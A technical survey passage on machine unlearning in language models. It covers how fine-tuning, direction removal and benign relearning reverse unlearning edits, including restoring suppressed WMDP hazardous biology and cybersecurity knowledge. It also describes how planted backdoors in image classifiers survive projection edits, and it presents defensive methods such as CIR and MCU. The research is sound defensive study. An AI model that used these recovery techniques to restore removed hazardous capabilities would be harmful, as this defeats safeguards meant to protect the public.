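The repair also restored most of the model's other behaviour. Youssef and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. It fell from 11.6 after the edit to 0.2 after the repair for GPT-J, and from 9.0 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5. On six language tasks, repaired Llama 3 models scored about as well as the edited ones.

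### Edits of equal rank that are harder to find

A single-fact AlphaEdit update has rank one in each matrix it changes, like a ROME update. To undo one, Youssef and colleagues had to drop 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, more than half of the 4,096 available. This restored 81% of the original outputs in GPT2-XL and 64% in Llama 3. They attribute the difficulty to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edit less prominent among the large components. MEMIT spreads an edit over five matrices, as AlphaEdit does, but dropping 54 components from each was enough to restore 75% of the original outputs for a MEMIT edit in Mistral-7B. Rank can't explain these differences, because each edit has rank one in every matrix it changes.

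Raising the rank affected recovery less than the projection did. When Youssef and colleagues edited 1,000 facts at once instead of one, which raised the rank roughly a thousandfold, the best recovery fell by at most eight percentage points. With MEMIT, it fell from 75% to 67% in Mistral and from 55% to 47% in Qwen2.5, though they had to drop far more components to reach those levels. With AlphaEdit, it stayed at 81% in GPT2-XL and fell by one point in Llama 3.

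The procedure behind these results searches only for large components and uses no examples of correct answers. A relearning attack does use such examples, so an edit that is hard to detect among the singular components of W′ could still be easy to reverse by fine-tuning. The experiments also restored single facts that had been overwritten with false ones, a narrower task than restoring a whole unlearned subject.

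Dropping the top components removes all edits in a matrix together. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026) describes a method for undoing only some of them. The method learns to shrink individual entries of the top singular vectors and keeps the others. The main tests placed 100 edits in a model and reversed either one or 50.

Reversing 50 ROME edits in GPT2-XL raised its agreement with the original model on the reversed facts from 21% to 96%. It agreed with the edited model on 74% of the facts that were supposed to stay edited. In Llama 3, agreement on the reversed facts rose from 28% to 76%, and agreement on the facts that were supposed to stay edited was 84%. MEMIT edits in Llama 3 were harder to separate, with 59% agreement on the reversed facts and 55% on the others. Single-layer edits were generally easier to reverse than edits spread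 over several layers.

The results suggest that a hundred edits in the same matrix can remain largely separate, and that someone could remove one without first undoing the whole update. However, anyone using the method must know which facts to reverse. The method is also trained on an approximation of the original, made by dropping the top components, so errors in that approximation limit its accuracy. The simpler approach of editing the 50 facts back towards their old answers performed about as well on one of the two datasets, where, for ROME edits in Llama 3, it restored the same 76% and preserved 91% of the other edits.

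### One direction per subject in RMU

An unlearning edit can have a low rank even when the forget set contains many texts. For example, if RMU's update to a weight matrix only added multiples of RMU's fixed target direction to the matrix's output, the update would have rank one.

In 2024, researchers tested how much of RMU's effect depends on this direction. They used a version of Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. For each subject, they estimated the direction from the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations, then prevented the unlearned model from using it.

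The model had produced gibberish when asked about hazardous topics. Removing the direction made its answers coherent again and recovered about 71% of the score lost on the WMDP biology questions and 45% of that lost on the cybersecurity questions. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore interference that blocked access to the knowledge.

The rest of the loss remained, even though the model could write normally. Some answers were fluent but differed from the original model's. RMU may have repurposed neurons that used to contribute to answers about these subjects, in which case removing the interference would not restore their contribution. Preliminary tests of this hypothesis were inconclusive. The repair may also have caused some of the remaining loss, since blocking a direction removes whatever the original model used it for.

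These figures measure how much a single direction accounts for. They do not estimate what an outsider could recover, because the researchers used the original model to find the direction. The researchers also did no training, so a relearning attack might recover part of what remained missing.

### Cancelling an edit and routing around it

LUNAR (LLM unlearning via neural activation redirection) resembles RMU but is designed to produce sensible refusals instead of gibberish. It retrains one matrix so that questions about the forgotten material produce activations that lead to answers such as "I don't know". In 2026, a researcher tested it on Llama-2-7B, using invented legal contracts as the forget set.

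Comparing the weights before and after unlearning showed that their difference, ΔW, was nearly rank one. Suppressing its main direction raised accuracy on the forgotten contracts to 1.00. The edit had left all the tested facts in the rest of the model, and the correction was as small as expected from the exact-inverse argument.

The researcher also estimated the direction without the original weights, from differences between the unlearned model's activations on questions it refused and questions it answered. This estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the direction found from ΔW, but correcting for it restored accuracy only to 0.45, and stronger corrections made the output incoherent. This is probably because a rank-one update uvᵀ adds u multiplied by v·x, which varies with the input x, so a correction that uses u without v can be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others.

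Both of these tests tried to cancel the edit. Another test used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. Before this training, the unlearned model answered correctly on about 5% of single attempts, but with 16 attempts per question it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once. Training rewarded answers that were close to the correct text, and single-attempt accuracy rose to 60%.

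Most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited matrix, and the matrix itself changed little. The model had learned to bypass the edit. If earlier layers remove an input's component along the edit's input direction, the redirection stops working even though ΔW is still in the matrix.

This weakens the link between the size of an edit and the size of the correction. A correction doesn't have to equal −ΔW to make ΔW ineffective, and how hard the edit is to bypass depends as much on the layers before it as on the edit itself. An edit with many input directions, or edits in several layers, might be harder to bypass, but the experiment covered only one edited layer.

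The 0.60 is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the 1.00. The reward compared the model's answers with the correct ones, so training gave the model information about the forgotten facts. The reported score was also measured on the forget set rather than on held-out facts. However, the model gave some correct answers in repeated attempts before this training, which suggests that it still held at least some of the knowledge. All three tests used a small synthetic dataset, and knowledge from ordinary pretraining is probably distributed more widely through a model.

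### A projection edit with a guarantee at one layer

ROME and LUNAR have no proof of what they remove. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for an edit that deletes activation directions entirely. At a chosen layer of an image classifier, they find the k directions along which forget-set activations stand out most from the normal spread of retain-set activations, then change the weights so that the layer ignores these directions.

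The guarantee applies to linear probes, which distinguish forget data from retain data using a weighted sum of the activations. Let π be the share of forget data in the test, and let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations that remains after the edit, measured in units of the retain set's spread. With t = π‖δ‖², a probe can explain at most t/(1 + t) of the variation in group membership. If a tenth of the data are forget data and the averages differ by 10 units, the limit is 91%. If the edit shrinks the difference to 0.3 units, the limit falls to 0.9%.

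The theorem covers only the edited layer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this restriction matters. They removed the digit 3 from a network that recognises handwritten digits. A probe explained 1.4% of the variation at the edited layer, consistent with the theorem, but 46% one layer later.

Information can reappear in this way because a linear probe detects differences between averages, and the next layer can create such a difference. Suppose the retained images all have a value of 0 along some direction, while the forgotten images have +1 or −1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so the probe detects no difference. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, the forgotten images average 0.5, and a probe can partly separate the groups again.

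A second experiment, which used backdoors, showed that layers before the edit also keep their information. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model, such as assigning a certain label to every image with a small patch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in an image classifier and assumed that the defender knew 10% of the poisoned training images. The edit reduced the share of images on which the trigger worked from 77–100%, depending on the kind of backdoor, to 1.5–7.8%. Retraining without the known poisoned images barely helped, because the model learned the trigger again from the unknown ones.

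Judged by outputs, the edit did better than retraining. But when the edit was in the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images brought the success rates back to between 76% and 100%. An edit in a middle layer took five steps to reverse. The eight poisoned images could have taught the trigger anew, so the researchers gave a clean model the same training step, and its success rate stayed at 1% to 2%. The edited model had therefore kept what it needed to respond to the trigger.

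Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of outputs alone can rule out this outcome. For any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs but has a hidden layer that contains all of the original model's features and connects to the output with weights of zero. In their digit experiment, deleting the output for "3" brought accuracy on that digit to zero without changing any hidden layer. They therefore compare each layer with models retrained without the data. By that standard, projection edits can also remove too much, because probes found less trace of the digit in the edited models than in the retrained ones. These experiments did not include language models.

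### A low-rank edit that does delete data

The same study includes a case where a low-rank edit is equivalent to retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers whose features are fixed, hand-designed filters, so only the final weights depend on the training data. The exact formula for these weights is W = A⁻¹B, where B is a sum over the training examples and A is another such sum plus a small constant term.

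Deleting an example means subtracting its terms from both sums. If the example has features φ and target t, the weights change by A′⁻¹φ(φᵀW − tᵀ), where A′ is the new A. This is a column times a row, so the update has rank one. The result is exactly the model that retraining without the example would produce. The shortcut matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests, including some that involved further stages of the training process.

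A rank-one update can reverse the edit, but, as with a full projection, it requires what the edit erased, here φ and t. The new weights contain no information about φ and t beyond what the remaining data provide, so an attacker with only the new model would have to get the deleted example elsewhere.

Also having the old model helps an attacker, as it did with the edits that Sun and colleagues studied. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two versions, they ranked a randomly chosen deleted record as more likely to have been deleted than another record 89% to 98% of the time.

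Exact deletion reduces accuracy. With hand-designed features, the classifier labelled only 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover the data used to train that network. A language model learns its features and its facts in the same training run, so a developer has no such sums to subtract a text from.

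## Why fine-tuning restores high-variance directions first

Xiao and colleagues argue that how easily fine-tuning reverses unlearning depends on which directions were changed, because fine-tuning restores high-variance directions fastest. Rank, by contrast, couldn't explain why AlphaEdit's edits were so much harder to remove than MEMIT's.

### Measuring change and recovery by direction

Xiao and colleagues studied the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. They recorded each block's output, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at every token of a forget set of cybersecurity facts from WMDP. They computed the principal components of these outputs separately for each of the 32 layers. The first few components captured most of the variance, and the many others each contributed little.

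Next they unlearned the facts with gradient ascent and attacked the result by fine-tuning on four fifths of the forget set. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, hᵤ the same activation after unlearning and hᵣ the same activation after the attack. Two ratios describe what happened along the principal component vₖ:

change ratio = |(hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − h₀)·vⱼ|

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ

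The change ratio is one direction's share of the total change that unlearning caused. The recovery ratio is the fraction of that direction's change that the attack reversed. Suppose unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along one direction and from 1 to 0.5 along another. The change ratios are 94% and 6%. If the attack brings the two values back to 9.6 and 0.515, the recovery ratios are 95% and 3%.

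The measurements on Llama followed the same pattern. Most of the change was in the leading components, and their recovery ratios were often above 90%, much higher than those of the low-variance components. The pattern was also the same with NPO and RMU as with gradient ascent, with forget sets a quarter of the size, and when Xiao and colleagues used LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 instead of full fine-tuning. Allowing an edit a higher rank therefore did not, by itself, move it into low-variance directions.

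A model could regain 90% of an activation and still get the question wrong, so these activation ratios alone don't prove that the high-variance directions restore the model's ability to recall the facts.

### Why unlearning concentrates its changes

Xiao and colleagues' first theorem, on the change ratio, assumes that training moves the weights only slightly, as does Jang, Lee and Ryu's result on LoRA. Under this assumption, each training example changes the activations by an amount that depends on its gradient.

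A method that pulls an activation h towards a target t applies a push proportional to h − t. If the targets are small and unrelated to the activations, the pushes vary along the same directions as the activations, with variance σₖ² along component k. Over many independent steps these pushes add up, and the expected squared change along component k is proportional to σₖ², apart from a small noise term.

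In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, the squared changes would have a ratio of 100 to 1, so the changes themselves would have a ratio of 10 to 1. The change ratio uses absolute changes, so it would be about 91% for the first direction and 9% for the second. Xiao and colleagues write that the change ratio mirrors each component's share of the variance, which would be 99% and 1%, but by their own derivation it is proportional to the standard deviation.

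The theorem requires further assumptions for particular methods. For gradient ascent and NPO, the gradients must vary along roughly the same principal directions as the activations. For RMU, the fixed target vector must be small compared with the largest variance. RMU's design does not guarantee this, but the measured pattern still held for RMU.

### A law for the speed of recovery

The second theorem says that after T steps of relearning, the recovery ratio along component k is about

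1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. A single linear layer shows where this comes from.

The attack starts from the edited weights W + ΔW. On an input a, the edited layer's output differs from the original by ΔWa. Suppose the attacker knows the original outputs and minimises half the average squared difference from them. The gradient is then ΔW·M, where M is the average of aaᵀ over the attacker's inputs, so a training step with learning rate c replaces ΔW with ΔW − cΔW·M.

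Multiplying a principal direction vₖ of M by M only rescales it (Mvₖ = σₖ²vₖ), so each step multiplies the part of the edit along vₖ by 1 − cσₖ². After T steps, a fraction (1 − cσₖ²)ᵀ of that part remains, and fine-tuning has undone the rest. This fraction is close to exp(−cσₖ²T) when each step removes only a little.

Take the variances of 100 and 1 again, with c = 0.01, so that cσ² is 1 for the first direction and 0.01 for the second. (A "step" here stands for a unit of training made up of many small updates, since the exponential form is inaccurate for large ones.)

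| Steps | Recovery, cσ² = 1 | Recovery, cσ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The second direction needs a hundred times as many steps because its variance is a hundred times smaller. The size of the edit doesn't appear in the formula. If a developer made ΔW ten times larger, the same attack would undo the same share of it in the same number of steps, but leave ten times as much.

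Recovery speed depends on the edited outputs as well as on input variance. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues approximate the rate for a real layer as the product of how strongly the attacker's inputs use an input direction and how strongly the loss responds to an output direction. Fine-tuning could therefore be slow to reverse an edit along a high-variance input direction if the edit changed outputs that barely affect the attacker's loss.

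The derivation for one layer is exact except for the exponential approximation, but its assumptions favour the attacker. The original weights must minimise the attacker's loss, and the attacker's inputs must vary along the same directions as the forget inputs. In a deep network, the weights must also stay close enough to their starting point for the linear approximation to hold.

In their proof for the deep network, Xiao and colleagues state the exponential law without deriving it. They assume that a training example affects activations equally in all directions, whatever the input. Under that assumption, minimising squared error would repair every direction at the same speed, so the dependence on σₖ² must come from somewhere else. The single-layer argument supplies this dependence, but for directions in a layer's input, whereas their measurements used the MLP block's output. The law explains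 why lower-variance directions should recover less, but it is less reliable for predicting how many steps a given attack would need.

### Shared components and held-out facts

The matrix M averages aaᵀ without first subtracting the mean activation, so a direction that every forget input shares behaves like a high-variance direction. In example A, every input has the form 3v + zᵢ. All the inputs have the same component along v, so their ordinary variance along v is zero, but an attack still repairs v fastest. Xiao and colleagues also treat the mean as a leading component in the unlearning method they built on these results.

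This also explains why the edit W − u(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)ᵀ was as easy to reverse as W − uvᵀ, although it had no component along v. It does have a component along the average input, 3v + (z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)/1000. That component is only about 1% of the edit's length, but it accounts for the edit's entire effect on the forget inputs. How easily an edit can be reversed therefore depends on the direction through which it acts on the forget inputs, which may not be the direction of most of the weight change.

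The recovery law alone offers little protection, because an attacker who can run three training steps can usually run 300. Xiao and colleagues therefore add an argument about held-out facts. They split the activations along each direction into a part shared by texts on the same topic and a part peculiar to each text. If ρ is the shared fraction of the variance and the attacker trains on batches of B examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise is about √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)). With 16 examples per batch, the ratio is 12 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. When ρ is 0.01, the examples mostly change the weights in unrelated ways, and more training on them doesn't teach the model the changes required to recover the held-out facts.

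Xiao and colleagues assume that ρ is close to one for high-variance directions and close to zero for low-variance ones. This is plausible, but their argument depends on it and they didn't measure it. A low-variance direction could still carry something that all the forgotten facts share. A patient attacker could then restore it from a few examples.

Example B fits this argument and the argument about rank equally well. Its 1,000 directions prevented any held-out recovery, but each mattered to only one input in a thousand, so each also had very little variance. An edit spread over many directions will usually include low-variance ones, because there are few high-variance directions.

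### Where attacks and unlearning methods put their updates

Sondej and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying weight updates instead of activations. They used the same model but a different forget set, the WMDP biology facts, and examined one layer in detail. They took the first 400 principal components of the activations entering that layer's MLP block on forget text and measured how much of various quantities fell within the top 50.

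For a weight update ΔW, the share of its squared size within the top 400 directions that lies in the top 50 is ‖ΔWV₅₀‖² / ‖ΔWV₄₀₀‖², where the columns of V₅₀ and V₄₀₀ are the top 50 and top 400 directions. This share would be 12.5% for an update spread evenly over the 400 directions. It was 34% for a simulated attack of 50 fine-tuning steps on forget data, and between 33% and 41% for the updates of existing unlearning methods, including NPO. The top 50 directions also held 36.4% of the variance of the retain text, so editing the weights along them disturbs text that the model should still handle normally.

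All these shares are fractions of what falls within the 400 analysed directions. Those directions hold only about 28% of the retain text's variance, so the top 50 hold about 10% of the total. Likewise, 50 directions hold a third of the part of the attacker's update that lies within the 400, not a third of the entire update. The layer has 4,096 input directions, and the calculation leaves out whatever part of the update lies in the other 3,696.

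The strength of the overlap also depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker and the unlearning methods put 50% to 62% of the analysed part of their updates into the top 50 directions. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the attacker put 17% to 27% there, depending on the layer, which is not far above an even spread.

Two updates can lie in the same directions without one reversing the other, because the squared lengths in this measure ignore sign and don't measure the outputs. Xiao and colleagues' recovery ratio does measure reversal, so the two studies together give stronger evidence than either alone. Theirs shows that relearning moves activations back along high-variance directions, and the other shows that the weight changes of attacks and ordinary unlearning methods concentrate in similar places.

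In data from Sondej and colleagues, the high-variance directions distinguish the forget text better, in relative terms, than the low-variance ones do. The ten highest-variance directions held 19.3% of the variance of the forget text and 4.5% of that of the retain text, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the shares were 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. This casts some doubt on their description of the low-variance directions as specific to the forget set.

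What the directions represent helps to reconcile these findings. On Llama 3.2 3B, the high-variance directions corresponded to topic-specific words, such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and to very common words such as "the". Low-variance directions responded most to narrow details specific to individual facts, such as a particular laboratory strain. An attacker with other facts on the same topic therefore has plenty of examples of these words but few of these details.

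### Why harmless text can revive forgotten facts

The same reasoning applies to text that contains none of the forgotten facts. In example A, the edit W − uvᵀ subtracts 3u from the output for every input that contains 3v, including harmless ones. If fine-tuning repairs the output for one harmless input of the form 3v + z, where z is perpendicular to all the other vectors, it returns nine tenths of what every forgotten fact lost. If the input is v + 3z instead, it returns only one tenth. Fine-tuning on harmless text therefore revives the forgotten facts only if the text shares directions with them and the edit has damaged the model's output for that text, because without that damage training has nothing to repair.

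Hu and colleagues first described this effect, which they call benign relearning. In one experiment, a judge model rated answers to hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.3 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 6.2 after fine-tuning on general background text that did not answer the questions. In another experiment, a model memorised a Harry Potter excerpt and then unlearned it. After training on general facts about the main characters, it could again reproduce much of the excerpt's wording.

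To see what makes this possible, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the fine-tuning lists didn't contain that name. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, it came back in every test after 17 steps. With three occurrences it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without removing the link between them.

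The choice of relearning text also mattered, and its form seemed to matter more than whether it contained the relevant word. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish. Lists of women's names, which included neither "Anthony" nor "Mark", restored it in 20%.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this directly by separating form from topic. Its main experiments use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made a model forget ten of the authors and then tried to recover their full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, while the other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

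To score similarity of form, the paper divides the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another by the length of the longer sentence, then subtracts the result from one. The same-form set scored 0.45 and the same-topic set 0.23. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or a third method, fine-tuning on the same-form set brought back more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the same-topic set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-topic set recovered nothing even with long training.

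The result is striking because the same-topic set contained the forgotten names. A typical answer gave an author's full name and place of birth. The same-form set contained none of these names, so it can't have taught the model the answers.

Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the same-form questions produced gradients in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten answers would have. The gradients from the same-topic questions were much less aligned with that direction. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and had suppressed the names themselves less. Once training on other authors restored the phrasing, the model could produce the names again.

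Sondej and colleagues found a similar overlap in a model that had not undergone unlearning. They computed the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with the change for other facts. The overlap was 84% for facts about other capitals and only 7% to 10% for sentences such as "Water contains hydrogen". For translations of the original sentence, it was about 50% in German and Spanish but weak in Russian and Portuguese. The translations overlapped less than the facts about other capitals did, even though they have the same meaning as the original, which suggests that meaning does not determine the overlap.

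A phrase that recurs in every answer is the kind of feature that inputs in the forget set share, like v in example A. The syntactic explanation would then be a special case of the one based on directions, although neither study measured how much variance such phrases account for.

The TOFU researchers also tested the remedy their explanation suggests. They paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, which lowered the similarity between the relearning questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, fine-tuning no longer brought back any names. Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember. Its answers about them scored 0.41 for similarity to the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions. This fits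 the second condition above, because the original edit had badly damaged the model's answers to harmless questions, which gave fine-tuning a lot to repair.

The evidence outside TOFU is weaker. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, showed that relearning works better when its text is closer in topic to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this effect to larger text sets receiving more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage of closely related text mostly disappeared, and for Harry Potter facts even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well. But the similarity scores of the three Harry Potter text sets were too close together (0.177 to 0.189) to establish that form was the cause. The unlearning may have been so shallow that almost any further training would have undone it.

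Facts in TOFU also enter the model through fine-tuning, which could make them behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to explain benign relearning mathematically, but only for knowledge that fine-tuning installed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) derives a similar linearised formula for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It gives the unlearned model and a model retrained without the facts the same harmless training, then compares them. Few language-model experiments include this comparison, which separates revival from ordinary learning.

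Fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't always restore unlearned facts. When Sondej and colleagues used NPO to unlearn WMDP biology facts under a strict limit on disruption, the average probability of a correct answer fell only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text then raised it to 14.2%, while Wikipedia text left it at 13.7%. The biology text raised the original model's score by about as much, so these results show no clear sign of benign relearning. They are also a weak test of it, because NPO had removed so little in the first place.

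In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, LoRA restored forgotten names faster and more completely than full fine-tuning did, so a low-rank correction was enough to recover them. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, relearning raised the rating to 5.2 after gradient ascent with LoRA and to 6.2 after gradient ascent on all the weights. These scores don't support their conclusion that unlearning with LoRA is especially easy to reverse.

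### Forgetting that fades without an attacker

A developer who receives deletion requests over months or years has to unlearn repeatedly, and each edit may use some of the same directions as earlier edits. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that later edits can bring back what earlier ones removed.

The theory starts from a linear model like the single layer above. Each relearning step multiplies the edit along a direction by 1 − cσ². Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so each step multiplies the deviation from the original fit by 1 + cσ². If every request uses the same directions and multiplies the deviation along them by at least 1 + ρ, the deviation grows by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ after n requests. With ρ = 0.05, that factor is about 19 after 60 requests. Training on retain data slows this growth and can stop it where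 the retain data use the shared directions strongly enough.

A model whose weights kept growing like this would soon become useless. Shi and colleagues argue that if a model stays useful, one of two things must be limiting the growth. Updates along the shared directions can shrink, so later requests remove less, or new updates can cancel old ones, so knowledge removed earlier returns.

They tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers over long sequences of removal requests. When each request removed a random 1% of the training images, all five methods became less effective, and by the last request, accuracy on the images to be forgotten was about 33% higher on average than when the same methods handled a single request. When each request removed a whole class, two methods that train on wrong labels continued to remove new classes fairly well, but the models began to recognise earlier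 classes again. With one of these methods, SalUn, the model again recognised most of the classes it had forgotten in requests 35 to 60, without being shown those images again.

The updates behaved roughly as the theory suggests. They shrank where forgetting became less effective, and a decreasing share of each update lay along the main shared direction. The updates along that direction switched between positive and negative around the requests whose classes later returned, as they would if new edits were cancelling old ones.

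The theorem proves only that the deviation grows, which by itself would make forgetting stronger. Shi and colleagues argue informally that training restrains this growth in a way that brings memories back. They also estimated the shared direction from the same updates they compared with it, so large early updates could have dominated the estimate and made later ones look unrelated to it.

A simpler explanation, which follows from example A, is that the developer carries out benign relearning by accident when training on retain data. If one request subtracts uvᵀ and the next includes training on a retained text of the form 3v + z, restoring the model's output on that text also restores nine tenths of what the first request removed.

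For language models, the evidence is mixed and comes from short sequences of unlearning requests. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) tested three successive requests on GPT-2 and found that the model tended to relearn forgotten content under one of the comparison methods, but not under the paper's own method. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four requests on news articles. With one method, the forgetting score for each new request rose from 0.56 to 1.00, but knowledge that the model should have kept fell by 37%. A variant that separates forget and retain activations lost only 3% of that knowledge, but its forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60.

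Some recent methods try to prevent this interference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) stores the activation directions that earlier requests used and steers new updates away from them, so that the loss on each earlier forget set stays close to its previous value. This protects earlier edits from the developer's later updates, but an attacker who fine-tunes the released model can ignore the restriction.

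## Unlearning methods that edit low-variance directions

If fine-tuning restores high-variance directions first, a developer can try to avoid editing them. Three related methods do this at different points in training. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes high-variance directions from the vectors that make up each weight update. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes them from the activations before computing the loss. RepSelect adds up the gradient over the whole forget set, shrinks its largest directions, and then changes the weights once.

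### How unlearning Paris affects Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that there are many ways to make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model can lose the link between France and Paris, but it can also lose the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that "is" leads to an answer. Most of these changes affect other sentences too.

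The 84% overlap between the fact that Paris is the capital of France and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" is the cosine similarity of their gradients. If the gradients are equally long, a small step that makes Paris harder to recall also makes Madrid harder to recall, by 84% as much. The overlap was 37% for Solitude and 19% for Edoras, both fictional capitals, and about zero for the ordinary sentence "The library is quiet".

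Sondej and Yang then tried to unlearn a fact about Paris without affecting one about Madrid. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to predict which parts of the update would do damage. When they blocked updates to individual weights, the effect on the Madrid fact was still 33% of the effect on a paraphrase of the target fact. Blocking whole rows and columns lowered this to 5%, because one unwanted entry in an activation affects an entire column of the update.

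### CIR filters the gradient

Single entries of an activation usually take part in representing several things, so CIR removes directions instead. For each weight matrix in the MLP blocks, it changes the usual update gaᵀ (output gradient times input activation) as follows:

1. On the first pass through the forget set, it records a and g for every token and leaves the weights alone. It then computes the mean and the principal components of each.
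2. On later passes, it removes 24 leading components from each activation and 36 from each gradient, starting with the mean.
3. It multiplies the filtered vectors to get the weight update.
4. After every pass, it recomputes the components, because they drift as the model changes.

The single-layer examples above show why both the activations and the gradients need filtering. Suppose the activation for fact i is 3v + zᵢ and its gradient is u + uᵢ, where v and u are common to all facts. Filtering only the activations leaves the update Σ(u + uᵢ)zᵢᵀ, which still subtracts the same u from every output, so repairing one fact helps repair the others. Filtering both leaves Σuᵢzᵢᵀ, the edit in example B, where repairing one fact did not restore the others at all.

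Sondej and Yang pair CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking. For an MLP block with original output o₀ and current output o, the loss is the dot product o·o₀, with negative values set to zero, divided by the average squared length of the original outputs. It reaches zero once the current output is perpendicular to the original. They apply it to layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The filtering contributed more than the new loss. On WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, an older loss called Circuit Breakers left accuracy at 57.2% after a fine-tuning attack. Adding CIR, the filtering method, lowered this to 43.7%, and then switching to the new loss, MLP breaking, lowered it to 37.4%.

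Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on WMDP-Bio and 30 times as much on WMDP-Cyber. The workshop abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives ratios of 30 and 6. These ratios are unstable because the baselines barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means the best baseline lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

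### MCU filters the loss

MCU computes the mean direction and the top K − 1 principal components of the original model's activations on the forget set. It then defines an operation P that removes these K directions from any activation. RMU normally minimises ‖h − cr‖², where h is the current activation, r is a random direction and c sets the distance. With MCU, it minimises ‖Ph − cr‖². The MCU version of MLP breaking similarly compares Po with Po₀.

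Changing h along a removed direction no longer lowers the loss, so the gradient pushes h only along the remaining directions. However, MCU doesn't filter the weight update itself, so h can still move along the removed directions as a side effect.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP-Cyber, WMDP-Bio and Years, a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. They measured accuracy as the average probability the model gives to the correct option, and unlearned until it was near the 25% expected from guessing. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on four fifths of the facts. The table shows the highest accuracy on the remaining fifth during the attack.

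| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
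| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone lowered post-attack accuracy only slightly, by 0.7 to 3.8 points on the two WMDP sets. Only RMU on Years improved by more than that. CIR combined with MLP breaking lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it by another 3 to 9 points.

A likely reason is that MCU filters outputs but not inputs. In the example with shared v and u, removing u from the gradients leaves Σuᵢ(3v + zᵢ)ᵀ. This edit still acts through v, so it changes every fact's output in a shared way that an attacker can learn from a few examples. CIR removes v as well.

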